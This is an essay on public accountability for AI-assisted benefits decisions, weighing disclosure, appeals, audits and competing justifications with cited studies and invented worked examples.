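Suppose nobody at the office can explain how its software weighs the payroll records, and the office has lost too many caseworkers to go back to deciding claims by hand. People who want voters to control the office, or who think it owes claimants the truth, will want it to admit both problems.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people react to such news. About 1,200 people in the UK read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions made either by human officials or with AI. Average trust in government was 3.21 when human officials made the decisions, and 3.71 when the description mentioned only the benefits of AI. Other descriptions added a paragraph about one of three weaknesses: the AI was opaque, the government would become dependent on it, or people might be unable to challenge its decisions.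 Each of these reduced trust to below 3.21, even though the participants had also read about the benefits. About two thirds of them wanted the government to use less AI.

Even the purely favourable description made people feel they were losing control over government decisions. The policy would therefore count as a success if judged by trust, but not if judged by people's sense of control.

A defender of warranted trust can accept these results. If the weaknesses are real, people should trust the office less, so candour conflicts only with the aim of raising confidence, which already looked doubtful after the placebo audit. The participants also read about the weaknesses but not about any remedy. An office might lose less trust if it also explained what it was doing about them.

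But honesty can also lead people to trust the wrong office. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants, who tended to have less trust in people who disclosed using generative AI. Suppose two benefits offices use the same software and only one says so. If claimants react like the participants, they will trust the more honest office less.

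An office that stays silent about its software is taking a risk, since the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that trust falls even further if the use of AI is discovered later. But an office that expects not to be found out has a reason to stay silent. A law requiring every office to disclose its software would remove the advantage of silence, which no single office can do by disclosing its own.

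### An appeal that adds errors

Appeals correct some mistakes and introduce others. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which most objections to a grading system come from wealthy parents whose children rightly received low grades. If human reviewers wrongly raise enough of those grades, the total number of errors goes up.

The same could happen at an accurate benefits office. In an invented example, 500 of its 100,000 decisions a year are wrong, half of them refusals and half awards. Of the people it refuses, 5,000 appeal, including 200 who were wrongly refused. The tribunal corrects 180 of the 200 wrong refusals, but it also overturns 5% of the 4,800 correct ones, which adds 240 new mistakes.

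| | Without appeals | With appeals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong refusals | 250 | 70 |
| Wrong awards | 250 | 490 |
| All errors | 500 | 560 |

Some evidence suggests that people often do badly when they overrule software. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations about bail. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. None of the judges in the study were hearing appeals, and a tribunal that examines new evidence might do better. But the differences between the judges suggest that the quality of a tribunal's decisions would depend heavily on who sits on it.

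A harm minimiser need not object to the extra errors. A claimant who is wrongly refused can lose her home, while a wrong award costs the public £1,500, so preventing 180 wrong refusals could easily avoid more harm than 240 mistaken awards cause. The conflict is sharper when one person's gain is another's loss. If the awards come out of a fixed fund for poor families, or the raised grades take university places from better students, appeals may increase harm as well as error. Someone who thinks people are owed a hearing would still have a reason to allow appeals.

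Psyche recommends a right to be judged by a well-calibrated instrument, with reviews that go beyond individual cases to assess the instrument's overall performance. Such reviews would probably prevent more errors than appeals do. But with these reviews alone, a wrongly refused claimant would learn only that the instrument is usually right, and would have no one to correct her case.

Screening appeals could ease the conflict. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes that people should have to show only a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. If this test stopped half of the groundless appeals at the benefits office and none of the well-founded ones, the tribunal would make 120 new mistakes, and total errors would fall to 440. Claimants would need a decent explanation of the decision to meet even that standard, so the case for appeals also supports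 giving explanations.

### Four ways to unify the case

A common source for the justifications might settle such conflicts. If harm were all that mattered, the office could weigh the prevented refusals against the mistaken awards and act on the result. But a narrow definition of harm leaves out some reasons for accountability, and widening it to include them requires already accepting those reasons.

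Measuring everything as harm would also hide some disputes without settling them. According to the *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026), people deeply disagree about what harm is, and the judgements they make when they measure it can come to look like objective parts of the algorithm.

A more promising source is the idea that people are owed a justification for how others treat them. Henselmans and colleagues trace versions of this idea through the philosophers Rainer Forst, Jürgen Habermas, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. The idea can account for much of what the six families have in common. An official can't justify a careless rule to the people it hurts, which explains why harm matters. Those who hold power have to justify holding it, and a reckless manager has to answer to the claimant she put at risk. Habermas adds that justification should happen in a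 real exchange with the people affected, since someone reasoning alone addresses nobody in particular. On his version, even an office with justifiable rules still has to justify them to those people.

Assurance is harder to explain in this way. A manager choosing software wants to know which product works, but a company that declines to pay for an audit doesn't seem to wrong her. A defender could say that buyers are owed a market in which they can tell good products from bad. But if people are owed every arrangement that would benefit them, "owed" becomes as broad as the wide sense of harm, and any reason for a mechanism will count as a justification owed to somebody.

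Lechterman unifies the justifications in a different way, through what accountability does. He argues that it mainly serves to verify compliance with moral and legal principles that people have already settled. An auditor checks software against a standard of accuracy, and a tribunal checks a refusal against the income rules. This suggests that accountability gets its value from the standards it enforces. Lechterman points out that officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are highly accountable in many respects, but nobody would think their accountability made the regime better.

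His account does not easily cover people who ask for reasons before any standard exists. Suppose the office starts averaging claimants' incomes over three months, and no law or guideline sets the period. A casual worker asks why it isn't one month. The office has no standard to comply with yet, but her question is fair, and the office treats her badly if it ignores her.

Lechterman suggests that when people disagree about standards, calls for accountability may be prompts to clarify them. He concedes that accounts help people find problems and refine the standards, and that accountability can discourage violations of basic rights while people still disagree about much else. He also describes verification as accountability's primary job, which allows for others.

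These concessions explain why the casual worker's question is useful, since it might lead to a better rule, but not why she in particular should get an answer. Lechterman could reply that giving reasons to people affected by a decision is a settled moral standard. That may be true, but then the office would be complying with the standard by answering her, not verifying that it had complied, and the answer would be valuable because she was owed it.

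The remaining option is to accept several independent grounds and match them to different mechanisms. The office would have audits to find faults, explanations because claimants are owed them, and inquiries to make reckless managers answer for what they did. Flinders (2023), in *Loss of Balance?*, reports a similar view from the legal scholar Ellen Rock, who holds that whether there is too much or too little accountability depends on its rationale in a given context. Accepting several grounds fits the five mechanisms better than relying on any single one.

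However, it doesn't rank the grounds when they conflict, which is a serious weakness. An office could defend a secret audit on the ground that it reduces harm, and a pointless hearing on the ground that it respects claimants, without ever having to admit that either was a bad idea. People do weigh unlike things sensibly, for example when they choose between a well-paid job and an interesting one, but they have to satisfy only themselves. A public office may have to satisfy several forums that rank the grounds differently.

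### The cost of mixed aims

Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, studied an organisation in this position. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) administers the internet's address directory. Its critics expected it to be accountable, but they meant different things by this. Koppell distinguished five:

- *transparency*, or revealing what it does
- *liability*, or facing consequences
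- *controllability*, or doing what those in charge of it want
- *responsibility*, or following laws and norms
- *responsiveness*, or meeting the needs and demands of the people it serves.

An organisation that tries to meet all these expectations may follow its overseers' instructions at one moment and its customers' wishes at another, and end up satisfying neither. Koppell called this "multiple accountabilities disorder" and argued that it had caused difficulties for ICANN's leaders in its early years. A benefits office might behave similarly if it made its software stricter whenever the ministry complained about overpayments and more lenient whenever the tribunal complained about refusals. Claimants with identical incomes would then get different decisions depending on when they applied.

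Having several forums doesn't always cause this. In *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, Schillemans and Bovens (2011) drew on about 90 interviews to study five Dutch agencies that answered to a supervisory board as well as a ministry. The boards cost each agency only about €100,000 a year in fees, and they didn't paralyse anybody. There was some blame-shifting, and one official complained that some documents reached her department three times.

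Conflict was mild partly because the boards mostly judged the agencies by common sense and the agencies' own plans, and so didn't press for anything very different. That makes the result less reassuring. *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* (Aleksovska and Schillemans, 2022) tested the effects of the number of forums and of conflict between their demands separately, in an experiment with 270 Dutch regulators. Both affected how likely the regulators were to procrastinate or seek help, but conflict had the stronger effect. An office that answers to too many forums might therefore gain more from getting them to agree on priorities than from removing one.

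Mixed aims also make it hard to know what to measure. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that people who assess the impact of AI must justify their measures in two steps. Assessors should first choose a *conception* of a value such as fairness, meaning a specific interpretation that serves the value's purpose in the given setting. Then they should work out what to count.

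One of their examples is insurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers in one group cost an insurer an average of £300 a year each, and drivers in another group of the same size cost £500. If fairness means that people facing similar risks share the cost of bad luck, drivers in the two groups should pay £300 and £500 respectively. If it means that everyone shares all the risks, each driver should pay £400. An auditor who tested only for equal premiums would fail the insurer that charged £300 and £500, but would have given no reason to prefer the second conception of fairness.

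The benefits office faces the same choice when it assesses its own accountability. To find out whether its mechanisms reduce harm, it could count the money claimants lose through wrong refusals. To find out whether it gives people the reasons they are owed, it could test whether they can tell from their letters which figure to dispute. It would need another measure for control by parliament, such as how long it takes to change a rule when parliament tells it to. If the office averaged the three into one score, a fall in wrong refusals could hide that its letters had become unreadable.

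Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that choosing between conceptions will remain difficult. They recommend that assessors at least state which one they have adopted and why, so that others can challenge the choice.

### Agreement until the bill arrives

People who disagree about why an accountability mechanism matters can still support it. Their agreement could be what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, which people reach from different moral starting points, or the kind of truce he contrasted it with, which lasts only while it suits each side.

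A tribunal might prevent harm, check the office's power and give claimants a hearing. If better software makes errors rare, someone who supports the tribunal only to minimise harm may withdraw that support, but the other two arguments still stand. Having several arguments is a strength here, because the tribunal can still be justified if one of them fails.

The appeal will survive only if its remaining supporters think it is worth £2 million a year. Someone who wants claimants to have a hearing might be content with a phone call to an official willing to reconsider, and someone who wants to control the office might prefer to spend the money on a parliamentary inquiry. They all supported "an appeal", but they did not need to say what kind while the harm argument justified the cost. Koppell makes a similar point about accountability in general, that agreement on its importance hides disagreement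 about its meaning.

*Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support*, the registered plan for an Italian experiment with about 12,000 people, describes a way to test why people value appeals. Participants imagine that an algorithm allocates vouchers, and some receive information about unequal error rates. They then choose how many lottery tickets to give up for an explanation, an appeal or an independent audit. Surveys that ask only whether people approve of appeals can't reveal why they value them, because respondents don't have to give anything up. If participants gave up tickets for an appeal only when they heard about errors, they would seem to value it as protection against harm. If they gave up as many without that information, they might value the hearing itself, or they might assume that every algorithm makes mistakes.

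It also matters who agrees to a change and who is affected by it. Dong and colleagues found that people who didn't claim benefits overestimated how willing claimants were to let AI decide their claims, even when they could earn money by guessing correctly. The average error in the UK was small, at about four points on a 100-point scale. But most voters don't claim benefits, so a majority could agree to replace the tribunal with a cheaper audit while misjudging what the tribunal's users would accept.
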